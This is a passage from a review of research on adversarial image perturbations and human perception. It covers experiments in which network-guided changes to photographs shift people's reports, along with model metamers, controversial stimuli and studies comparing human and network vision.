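Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. A photograph appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it. After a short blank, the viewer chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and viewers had unlimited time to answer. Of the 130 trials in a session, 100 could show a perturbed picture. The other 30 were warm-up trials, trials with unaltered photographs, and very easy trials with a blue circle or triangle.

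The easy trials gave an estimate of how often each person answered without attending. If someone presses a random button on a fraction $\gamma$ of trials, the measured rate $\hat p$ of any answer is related to the true rate $p$ by

$$\hat p = p\,(1-\gamma) + \frac{\gamma}{9}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\hat p - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports an average lapse rate of 4.9% and a median of zero. For a participant with the average rate, the correction raises a measured 60% to 62.5%, so it accounts for very little of the results below.

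The four guide models were all ResNet-50 networks and differed only in their training. One was trained normally, and the others were adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each guide produced one untargeted perturbation of each photograph and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories. The researchers did not select or retouch the results.

For comparison, they also blended pictures, which shows what the same amount of change achieves without optimisation. The program drew a random photograph from the target category, mixed it with the original and scaled the difference back to the budget. Two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so at a budget of 30 the blend goes 23% of the way from, for example, a dog to a bird. The result is a clear dog with a faint bird over it.

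### What people reported

Untargeted perturbations of size 30 moved about 90% of people's reports out of the original category when they were computed on the guide network trained with a budget of 3. Perturbations of the same size had less effect on people's reports when they were computed on guide networks trained with budgets of 1 or 10.

The targeted perturbations are harder to explain away because the researchers chose the target category in advance. At size 30, people chose the target about 60% of the time with the guides trained at 3 and 10. Random guessing would give 11%, but a fairer baseline is how often people choose a particular wrong category for an unaltered photograph. They make errors on these photographs about 11.6% of the time, so each wrong category gets about 1.5% of answers if the errors are spread evenly. The blended pictures never rose above baseline at any size up to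 30, and the ordinary guide had no targeted effect.

Gaziv and colleagues also ranked the methods by the perturbation size at which people first chose the target more than 10% of the time. This size was 9 for the guide trained at a budget of 3 and 11 for the guide trained at 10. They report 47 for blending and 196 for the guide trained at 1, although they describe searching only up to 30, so these two figures probably mean "outside the range tested".

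To compare people with networks, the researchers showed the same pictures to a second network of each guide's design, trained from a different random start. This is fairer than testing the guide, because the gradients used to make the pictures came from neither the second network nor the viewers. With the adversarially trained guide, people and the second network were much closer in sensitivity than with the ordinary guide, but people still needed about twice the perturbation to be disrupted at the same rate. Some perturbations between these two sizes change the network's answer but not most people's. These are adversarial examples by the usual definition, so adversarial training at this level had reduced the mismatch with people without removing it.

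The researchers repeated part of the untargeted experiment at perturbation size 20, showing images for 17 to 800 milliseconds. The disruption was about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds and at most slightly higher at shorter durations, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a hurried glance. However, the test did not go beyond 800 milliseconds, and the researchers did not repeat it at size 30, the size behind the headline figures.

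They then varied the starting picture, keeping the perturbation size at 30. New photographs of the same nine kinds of animal gave a target rate of 51%, and arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media gave 55%. Random noise gave 70%, although for some targets the results often looked unconvincing. The method also worked for nine categories that the guide's output did not list in that form, including koala, octopus and zebra, though less strongly on average. For these, the program averaged the guide's internal features over 60 photographs of the animal and changed the picture to bring its features closer to that average.

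### Two animals in one picture

In another variation, the program targeted two categories at once: frog and bird, frog and insect, primate and crab, or primate and fish. Complete success would have meant that people chose each category half the time. The results fell short of that, but Gaziv and colleagues report that many pictures blended recognisable features of both animals rather than placing one beside the other. Targeting three categories was much harder within the same limit on image changes, and success depended heavily on the starting photograph.

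Pictures like these lie near a boundary between human categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* searches such boundaries directly for images on which people disagree. Such disagreement is weak evidence that anyone has been fooled, because a picture built to be half frog and half bird is the kind of ambiguous picture that Wichmann and Geirhos rule out.

Disagreement also matters for the main result, because a rate of 60% is an average over pictures and people. It could mean that six pictures in ten convince everybody, or that every picture convinces six people in ten. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from only two people per picture, and they list as an open question which effects all viewers share and which are specific to individuals.

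### Wormholes, or a dog in the picture

Gaziv and colleagues conclude that image space contains "wormholes", meaning that pictures people place in a very different category exist close to an arbitrary photograph, where most researchers had assumed perception to be stable. "Close" here means a distance of 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Random noise of that size raises people's errors only from 11.6% to 13.4%. The researchers take the 90% figure to suggest that wormholes are common, and the 60% figure to suggest that several categories, though not always all of them, can be reached from a given photograph.

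*Adversarial Examples* treats the same result as good news about networks. According to the essay, attacking an adversarially trained classifier amounts to searching for the smallest change that alters what a picture "really" looks like to people, and the attacks work on people because they and the network recognise nearly the same animals. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai instead cites the experiment as a sign that people aren't fully robust either.

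They can both cite it because the experiment doesn't settle whether the altered picture still shows a frog or whether the program, within its perturbation budget, has drawn a faint but real dog. If it has, "dog" is the correct answer. Everyone can accept the measured sensitivity and still disagree about what the picture shows.

Drawing a faint dog over a frog would not be enough, however. Blending did roughly that, and people still named the original animal. To eliminate 90% of the reports of a frog, the perturbation must also weaken the frog. The guide's gradients can both add the dog and weaken the frog. When Talbot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a photograph of an antelope more antelope-like, the buffalo standing behind it became blurred or nearly disappeared.

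### What a pixel budget can guarantee

The wormhole reading requires that a picture of a frog still shows a frog after any change within the budget of 30. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives strong reasons to doubt this. In one of its examples, a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in a photograph, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. In another, a strawberry replaces a hermit crab, at a distance of 22. If those distances use the same scale and picture size as the experiment, both replacements fit within its budget. Random changes of the same sizes are imperceptible. Replacing a small object will generally fit within the budget, because it changes few pixels.

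The paper then generalises the point. It calls a distance measure aligned with the true labels if, for any picture, every picture of the same class is nearer than every picture of another class. With such a measure, one could recognise objects perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so building it is at least as hard as solving object recognition. The L2 norm is far from aligned, so the fact that random noise of size 30 is harmless is little evidence of what a well-chosen change of that size does to the object.

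Tramèr and his co-workers also tested people. One of them altered 50 handwritten digits by hand in a pixel editor so that each looked to them like a different digit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 88% of the handmade examples, compared with 37% for an automatic method with the same limit. One network had been mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under changes of that size, scored against the original labels, but its labels matched the viewers' on only 12% of the handmade digits. These mismatches are best counted as the network's errors, because it kept the original label after the digit had changed.

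Digits are simple shapes and 0.4 is a large change, so this doesn't show that the animals in the nine-way task had really changed.

Some of the starting pictures were random noise, which contains no animal to misperceive. After a perturbation of size 30, people chose the target animal 70% of the time, so they must have been responding to something the perturbation added. Because they had to choose, some will have answered on weak evidence, and the researchers admit that many of these pictures were unconvincing. Even so, this is probably the study's best evidence that the perturbation budget is large enough to draw a recognisable animal. It fits the repainting account better than the account that vision has a flaw near each photograph.

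### When people and a network give the same wrong answer

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* comes closest to directly testing whether the original object remains recognizable. Bartoldson and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, to train a network to resist attacks that change each pixel by up to eight levels. Under attack, the network still misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the altered versions of those pictures and rated their confidence. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

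On average, accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower for the attacked pictures than for the clean ones. The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, which the researchers say the pictures clearly depict. They found no clear object in the rest.

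One caption in the paper presents such pictures as evidence of brittleness in human perception, while the main argument treats them as faulty test items whose labels no longer fit. The count of 727 can't decide between these readings, because the paper calls a picture invalid when people fail to name it. If vision did have wormholes, a picture that still showed a horse but made everybody say "dog" would also count as invalid.

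The researchers inspected the 280 pictures and saw plain examples of the wrong class, which supports the idea of repainting. But this is the team members' own judgement of tiny pictures, in which a few pixels can make up an animal's whole head. The 280 are also under 3% of the attacked test set, so a limit of eight levels seldom has this effect. Still, people could study these pictures at leisure and the wrong answer persisted, as it did up to 800 milliseconds in the nine-way task.

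On balance, the evidence supports the claim that small, well-chosen changes to an image can shift people's reports to almost any category. It gives much less support to the claim that those reports are errors, partly because viewers had to choose among nine buttons. A viewer who saw a frog with a dog's face could not report this, and the response would have counted as either no effect or a complete change of category. Letting viewers describe the images in their own words would distinguish these cases.

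The repainting account does not defend the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, because a perturbation that simply painted a convincing crocodile would still refute it. The conjecture survives because it covers only small perturbations, with an L2 distance of at most 3.9. In the nine-way task, the best guide needed a distance of 9 before even a tenth of answers went to the target. According to the project page of Gaziv and colleagues, studies of attacks on networks typically stay at or below 3, where their own method would have had little effect. A better guide might need less, but it would have to more than halve the distance to get even a tenth of answers within the conjecture's limit.

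### Altering pictures to teach

Members of the same group have since applied the approach to neurons in monkeys, as Gaziv and colleagues did in 2025, and to teaching. For teaching, Talbot and colleagues reversed the direction of the perturbation. They made pictures look more like the category they already belonged to:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\left( z_{y}(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{|C|-1}\sum_{c\neq y} z_c(x+\delta)\right)$$

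Here $z_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, $y$ is the correct class and $|C|$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha=0$ the program only raises the score of the correct class, and with $\alpha=1$ it also lowers the average score of the other classes.

They first checked that this helps recognition. Sixty-two people named animals from 16 categories after seeing each picture for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy was 75% on the original photographs and 84% on photographs enhanced by a change of L2 size 20, and the gains were larger on difficult pictures. Three standard photo-enhancement tools, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic setting, changed the pictures by more than that on average but had no significant effect. As in the nine-way task, the direction of a change mattered more than its size.

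L-WISE enhances training pictures and selects easy examples. Learners had to tell apart four species of moth, four types of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. The categories usually had arbitrary Greek names so that learners couldn't use prior knowledge. Learners saw 128 training pictures with feedback, then 40 unaltered test pictures without it. Enhancement began at size 8 and halved with each block of 16 pictures. L-WISE estimated how easy each picture was from the network's score for its correct class, and at first showed only the easiest tenth.

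The margin by which test accuracy exceeded chance grew by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue, and training took 20 to 23% less time. Accuracy itself rose by only 13 percentage points for moths and 9 for skin lesions. Talbot and colleagues also tested the parts separately on the moth and skin lesion tasks, where chance is 25%.

| Training pictures | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
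|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest enhancement first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| The same easier selection, shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (enhancement and selection together) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement works better when it fades over the session, whereas easy pictures seem to help in any order. The full method was not reliably more accurate than enhancement alone. Most groups had only about 30 people, so small differences between rows are weak evidence of real effects.

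With enhancement alone, learners studied altered images of moths and then did better on unaltered ones, so at least some of what the program strengthened must be present in real moths. In one species, it enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. Perturbations of these sizes therefore seem better described as strengthening real features than as tricking people into seeing the right species.

The guide can also represent a category too narrowly. At high perturbation budgets, enhanced pictures of benign moles all tended towards smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma obvious but hides how much real moles vary. The training photographs also came mostly from people with pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that altering a picture to be "more like melanoma" may make it more like melanoma on pale skin, and that trainees could learn this bias along with the diagnosis.

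## What people and networks share, and why

If perturbations computed on a network can influence people, people and networks must respond to some of the same things in a picture. Researchers can test how much they share by asking people about images that fool networks and were made without considering human vision.

### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments. Many of their pictures were "fooling images", patterns that show no object but that a network classifies with high confidence, such as coloured static labelled "centipede". The researchers told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess each answer. In Experiment 3b, they didn't mention the machine and asked only "What is this?" About 200 people signed up for each experiment, except the last, which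 had 400.

| Experiment and images | Choice | Participants counted as agreeing with the machine | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 48 fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 2: the same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a: the same patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3b: the same patterns, "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
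| 4: coloured static | Which of eight images fits the label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 5: perturbed digits | The nine digits other than the original | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 6: photographs with a small perturbed patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 7: objects with a perturbed surface texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) thought this share misleading and reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, which is the source of the mean agreement figures. In Experiment 3, a person guessing at random would match the machine on an average of one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By this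 rule, a group guessing at random would show 45% agreement. The 335 participants averaged about five matches, and none reached 24.

Five matches is still a real effect when chance would give one, but it came from a minority of the images. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. A few others plainly depicted the thing named, such as a chain-link fence. The images in between had some feature that fits the machine's label but also fits many others, and Dujmović and colleagues think people used these features to make educated guesses.

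They tested this by changing the wrong answers people could choose from. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". In one condition, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could involve such a curve. Across ten images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time with alternatives like these and 49.8% of the time with random ones (chance was 25%). The network was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the images instead. People agreed with the network far more often than chance on fooling images that other people had picked as most like the category, and less often than chance on those picked as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

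These two experiments can't establish how much people and networks really agree. Choosing hard alternative labels, or images that other people have already found unconvincing, lowers agreement, while choosing random alternatives raises it. The experiments do show that a single agreement figure means little without the list of images and labels used to measure it.

The results of the other three experiments are harder to explain by selection. In the third, people agreed with the networks 26% of the time on images made to fool ImageNet networks (chance was 10%), but close to chance on images made to fool networks that read digits. In the fourth, the researchers computed static images by following a network's gradient. People saw three of these beside photographs of a category and picked the one that fitted. They performed at chance overall, and not reliably better on any single image. The fifth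 used 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten convolutional networks. If these images fooled the networks through features that people also use, people should have agreed with the networks more often on them. Agreement was no higher than for images from the first experiment, and it fell slightly below chance with the harder alternatives. Transfer between networks is therefore a poor guide to transfer to people, at least for images that contain no object to begin with.

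Even perfect agreement between people and the network would not have made these images adversarial examples for people. Someone can predict that a short-sighted friend will mistake a coat on the door for a burglar without making the mistake herself. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing, since a cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one. Zhou and Firestone also accept that participants probably didn't recognise most of the images spontaneously. The experiments therefore show only that some of the information behind a network's answer is visible to people, and the two-picture experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues show about the same.

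A network that must distribute its confidence over a fixed list of labels can't express this distinction. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks might also distinguish the golden blob from a real bagel if their outputs allowed it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte later gave networks such outputs, with results described below.

### Features in the data

According to the best-known explanation of transfer, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same "non-robust" features. These features help to predict the label of an ordinary picture, but a small perturbation can reverse what they indicate. A perturbation that reverses them for one network will then reverse them for another, even if the two have quite different designs. The group's relabelling experiment indicated that perturbations carry real information about classes.

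This assumes that people and networks both use the features, and whether people do depends on where the features come from. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) give an example in *Controversial stimuli*. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera. Someone who has learned about animals by meeting them has no reason to notice those traces. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which one telltale pixel was added to the pictures in each category of a training set, and the networks learned to classify by that pixel alone. The texture of fur, by contrast, is a property of the animal, not the photograph. People might well share a network's sensitivity to patterns of that sort, which would fit the suggestion by Veerabadran and colleagues that both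 respond to higher-order image statistics. But the features account doesn't predict how many of a network's fragile features people share, and it would have been equally consistent with no effect on people at all.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) propose that perturbations also contain parts of objects that people could recognise, hidden by noise that differs from network to network. For each of 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, they made ten slightly noisy copies, computed untargeted perturbations for the copies on 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. The noise mostly cancelled, and outlines such as a shark or a tree frog emerged.

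People who saw only these averaged perturbations, rescaled to make them visible, named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. (The researchers excluded the best and worst scorers in each group of twelve.) A network not used to make the perturbations identified the class from 56% of the averaged ones, but from only 5.5% of those computed on a single network. Averaged perturbations also lowered networks' accuracy much more. When every colour value was changed by about five levels, the mean accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to 13.2% with averaged perturbations and to 63.3% with perturbations from one network. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline caused most of the drop. Applied alone, it lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while the background part left it above 60%.

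The shark in the perturbation is a negative of the shark in the photograph, so adding the perturbation reduces the contrast of the features that identify a shark. Menn and colleagues call this masking and find it mainly in untargeted perturbations. Targeted ones more often add features of the target class. Their results make both explanations of the brief-glimpse experiments plausible, that a perturbation hides features of the dog and that it adds features of a cat.

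The features may still have little effect on people, because the 80.7% refers to patterns that participants saw on their own and at high contrast. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a clear photograph of a shark leaves a clear photograph with slightly less contrast. The 5.5% also suggests that most of a single network's perturbation is specific to that network, which would help explain why such perturbations influence people so weakly.

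### Arguments from geometry

Some theorists argue that any classifier that ever makes mistakes, whatever it has learned, must misclassify some inputs that are close to ones it classifies correctly. This argument could apply to brains even if we don't know how they work.

Ford and colleagues (2019) connect adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes in random noise. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of a picture, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong. The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, an old theorem, says how far apart the errors and the remaining copies can be. If $\mu$ is below one half, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within a distance

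$$d = \sigma\,\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right|$$

of an error, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, although the total size of the noise grows with it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with a total L2 size of 30 has a $\sigma$ of 0.077. If the classifier gets one noisy copy in a thousand wrong, $d$ is 0.24. If it gets one in a billion wrong, $d$ is still only 0.46, or less than a sixtieth of the distance that the noise itself has moved the picture.

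The theorem assumes only a fixed division of all possible images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. In the nine-way task of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, people made errors on 13.4% of pictures with random noise of size 30. At that error rate, the formula would place a misclassified picture within about 0.09 of a typical noisy one, which is absurd because no one could see a change that small.

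The calculation goes wrong because people's errors don't form a fixed set of images. The same viewers got 11.6% of the unaltered pictures wrong, and many of those errors presumably came from lapses of attention, hard photographs and random variation in the brain. Applying the theorem to one picture requires knowing what share of its noisy copies most viewers get wrong on most trials. That share would have to be below about one in $10^{550}$ for all such copies to be more than 3.9 (the limit in the crocodile conjecture) away from a typical noisy copy. No experiment could measure such a low rate, so the theorem can't settle the question for people. The theorem also counts any change of answer as an error, even in the extremely rare case where random noise forms a recognisable crocodile. It covers errors of any kind near noisy copies, so it doesn't show that a small change to a chosen clean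 photograph can produce a chosen wrong answer.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) use isoperimetry differently, to show that smoothness is expensive. Suppose that a model with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ training examples, each made of $d$ numbers, so closely that it reproduces even the random errors in their labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the steepest slope of its output must then be at least

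$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For a million photographs of 150,528 values each, $nd$ is about 150 billion. The realistic figure is lower, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a way that satisfies isoperimetry, that the labels contain noise and that the model has memorised them. A brain doesn't learn by memorising a fixed list of labelled pictures, wrong labels included, and nobody knows what $n$ would be for one. A steep slope somewhere in image space also doesn't mean that every picture has an error near it.

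An older explanation, which Menn and colleagues trace to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so that many tiny changes add up. This would apply to brains to the extent that neurons respond in the same way, and recordings from IT show that single neurons can be very sensitive to small changes. None of these arguments explains why people and networks should make the same errors, so if they do, the cause must be what both have learned.

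### Images that only the network treats as the same

So far the comparison has concerned what networks respond to. They can also differ from people in what they ignore.

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the sensory system, such as a pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activations at a chosen stage for a photograph, then used gradient descent to adjust an image of random noise until its activations at that stage matched. Later stages receive only the matched stage's output, so the network must give both images the same label. If the network ignored only what people ignore when they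 recognise objects, people would recognise the new image too.

About 20 people in each experiment saw an image followed by a noise mask and chose among 16 categories. For all ten standard networks tested, people recognised the images well when the researchers had matched an early stage of the network, but accuracy fell towards chance when they had matched a late one. Many of the late-stage images look like noise. Results were similar for networks that had learned without labels and for networks trained on stylised pictures to rely less on texture. Listeners had the same trouble with metamers from two speech-recognition networks.

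A model metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the picture changes beyond recognition but the network's output stays the same. This is an extreme case of the excessive invariance discussed earlier. Adversarial training also made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, robustness did not correlate reliably with how recognisable the metamers were (correlation = 0.31, p = 0.099). This suggests that a network's resistance to attack is an incomplete guide to how closely it resembles human vision.

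A standard benchmark scores networks on how well they predict responses in the ventral stream. Across 26 networks, these scores did not reliably predict how recognisable the metamers were either. Three of the first five networks tested ranked first, second and fourth on the benchmark, yet people could hardly recognise any of their late-stage metamers. Anyone who builds an encoding model on such a network has to expect it to be insensitive to some changes that affect brain responses.

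Networks differ from one another as well as from people. Like people, other networks failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary network, and how well they did on a given set closely tracked how well people did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. Feather and colleagues doubt that each person has similar peculiarities, because changing a network's training or design can remove many of its own, but they can't test this without access to the activity inside a brain. *MAME* (2025) proposes to explore metamers with feedback from human viewers, which would not need such access.

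Two further papers suggest that whether metamers are recognisable depends partly on the search method. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that an image matched to several networks at once can look natural. Using many networks removes the quirks of each, as it did with the averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for images that lie far from the original and leave a network's response unchanged. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images much more accurately than they recognised metamers. So the images that produce the same response as a photograph include both recognisable and unrecognisable ones. A single unrecognisable image is enough to show that the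 network is insensitive to something people rely on, but nobody knows what proportion of the equivalent images are unrecognisable.

### Images on which networks disagree

Golan and colleagues compare networks with people by way of "controversial stimuli", images that two networks classify differently. People can't agree with both networks, so their answers always count against at least one. This avoids the awkward assumption that a perturbation has left the true label alone. For networks $A$ and $B$ and classes $a$ and $b$, the program starts from noise and changes the image to increase

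$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(a|x),\;1-p_A(b|x),\;p_B(b|x),\;1-p_B(a|x)\}.$$

The score is high only if network $A$ detects, for example, a 7 and no 3, while $B$ detects a 3 and no 7.

Thirty people rated 720 such images of digits, along with 100 ordinary digits, giving each image a separate probability for every digit, and they could rate all ten at zero. The networks could also reject every digit, because the researchers replaced the usual output, which has to distribute its confidence over the classes, with an independent yes or no for each class. This comes close to the test that Zhou and Firestone's suggestion calls for. When both networks had learned only to sort pictures into classes, the images usually looked meaningless to people, yet one network confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. Training a network on pictures that contained no digit didn't help. The researchers had searched for exactly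 such images, so the result doesn't show how common they are, but it does show that the forced choice wasn't the only reason networks labeled nonsense.

The best predictor of people's ratings of digits was a generative model, which learns what pictures of each digit look like and classifies a new picture by which digit would best account for it. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, rated by 60 more people, the best predictor was a network trained both to classify pictures and to model their distribution, followed by adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. The ranking also depended on the test, since an ordinary network did best on unaltered photographs, where most good classifiers agree. These experiments used digits and very small pictures, so the advantage of generative training may not carry over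 to full-sized photographs.

### Possible sources of human resistance

People are much harder to disturb than ordinary networks. Researchers have several ideas about why, but few have been tested directly.

The simplest explanation for why people and networks respond differently is that the eye never registers the perturbation. Zhou and Firestone argue that people see no gibbon in the altered panda because of limits in acuity and contrast sensitivity, which have little to do with how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity can't be the main difference. The same algorithm produced images that people could interpret and images that they couldn't, and there is no reason to think that only the second kind depended on invisible detail. Other attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose. This reply is convincing for fooling images and visible changes, but less so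 for perturbations like the panda's, because some changes are too faint to see.

Acuity also falls off away from the centre of gaze. If this protected people much, adding the retinal layer, which imitates the fall-off, should have made perturbations affect them more. Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable benefit from adding it. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the effects were so small that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

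Neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, and this noise might also protect people from adversarial perturbations. A minute change to a picture can't easily change the answer of a system that averages over random variation. Feather and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a first stage that imitates V1, using fixed edge filters and noise added during training. It resisted adversarial perturbations better than the standard version. But another AlexNet, which smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, was equally robust, and people recognised its metamers more easily. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the V1-like stage also changes the filters, and it measured robustness in networks, not in people.

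Eye movements could help protect people by shifting the image on the retina. Zhou and Firestone point out that a slight rotation or rescaling is often enough to restore a network's original answer to a panda-style picture. Elsayed and colleagues proposed that recurrent processing, the brain's feedback and sideways signals, also offers protection, which it could do by letting the brain correct its first interpretation. If either idea is right, perturbations should lose their effect as viewing time increases. In the timing experiment of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, perturbations from an adversarially trained network disrupted recognition about as much at 800 milliseconds as at 100. An eye movement takes roughly 200 milliseconds to begin, so viewers had time for more than one look. The result doesn't rule out either idea, because those perturbations may have added real features of another animal,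 which longer viewing shouldn't remove. A better test would use perturbations from ordinary networks and compare free viewing with a fixed gaze.

Recurrence in networks has been tested once, indirectly, when Golan and colleagues included two recurrent networks among their digit classifiers. The controversial images made for these networks had more visible structure but were still largely unrecognisable, and neither network predicted people's ratings nearly as well as the generative model did. Adding these kinds of feedback is therefore not enough to make a network classify digits as people do, though the much richer feedback in the visual cortex may still contribute to human perception.

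### Networks with a fly's wiring

Building a network with biological wiring is another way to test whether biology protects against perturbations. Researchers have mapped the connections in the fruit fly's visual system, and a model called flyvis uses that map, or connectome, to fix which of 64 cell types connect to which. Training the model to estimate motion sets the 734 remaining values. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) attacked trained versions of flyvis and convolutional networks trained for the same task. The input was a film of moving stripes, and an attack succeeded if the model's estimate of their direction was off by more than 90 degrees.

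The fly-based models were somewhat harder to fool than convolutional networks. Reversing their answer took a per-pixel change of 0.21 to 0.27 times the contrast of the stripes. At the two contrasts with the most data, this was about twice the change that fooled a convolutional network with the same number of parameters. The difference was much smaller for larger convolutional networks. Random noise of the same strength reversed no answers in 660 attempts.

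Dhawan then tested whether a perturbation made for one model also fooled another, first with the smallest perturbation that fooled the model it was made for, and then with a fixed limit of about a third of the contrast. The last column of the table gives the average similarity of the two models' gradients, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

| From → to | Transfer, smallest perturbation | Transfer, fixed limit | Gradient similarity |
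|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-based → fly-based | 14.8% | 61.2% | 0.137 |
| Convolutional → convolutional, same size | 29.2% | 50.0% | −0.076 |
| Convolutional → convolutional, other size | 27.1% | 42.7% | 0.027 |
| Fly-based → convolutional | 10.9% | 44.5% | −0.005 |
| Convolutional → fly-based | 10.7% | 24.9% | −0.005 |

Shared wiring did not consistently increase transfer. Transfer was lower among fly-based models than among convolutional networks of the same size with the smallest perturbations, but higher with the fixed perturbation limit. Dhawan treats the rates as descriptive, partly because the figures for those convolutional networks come from only 24 trials.

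The transfer between the two families is more interesting, since their gradients have almost nothing in common. In one of the controls, adding plain stripes that move the other way also reverses the answer, at about twice the strength for most of the models. Dhawan thinks the computed perturbations probably concentrate such opposing motion where the model is most sensitive. If Dhawan is right, part of this transfer occurs because the perturbations add real opposing motion, much like painting a dog over a frog. Any system that measures motion should respond to that, so this part of the transfer would happen even between systems that share no weakness.

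These tests used models instead of flies, and the models are an imperfect substitute. Flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of brightness gradients. Only three of the 50 fly-based models gave the matching response for either orientation of the pattern, and none did so for both.

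## Driving chosen neurons with synthesised images

Recording from an animal's visual cortex with an electrode is a more direct measurement than comparing people's answers with a network's. Researchers compute an image that should make one neuron fire strongly, show it to the animal, and count the neuron's spikes, the electrical pulses with which neurons signal. These experiments test whether anyone can predict and set a neuron's activity through the eyes, which a deliberate attack on a brain would depend on. They usually set no perturbation budget, and most don't start from a photograph, so they don't test whether small changes to an image affect neurons.

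Finding the image that best drives a chosen neuron is hard because there are far too many to test. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels allows about $10^{72{,}247}$ colour images. For decades physiologists chose stimuli by hand, guided by theory, earlier results and luck, and *XDream* notes that these may never have included a neuron's best stimulus. Researchers now search for it either by optimising images on a model of the neuron or by using the neuron's firing rate to guide the search.

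### Optimising on a model of the neuron

The model-based method relies on an encoding model, like the one that Yuan and colleagues fitted to IT recordings. An animal looks at hundreds or thousands of natural pictures, and the researchers fit the model to the responses. In its simplest form, it predicts the response of site $i$ as

$$\hat r_i(x) = w_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i.$$

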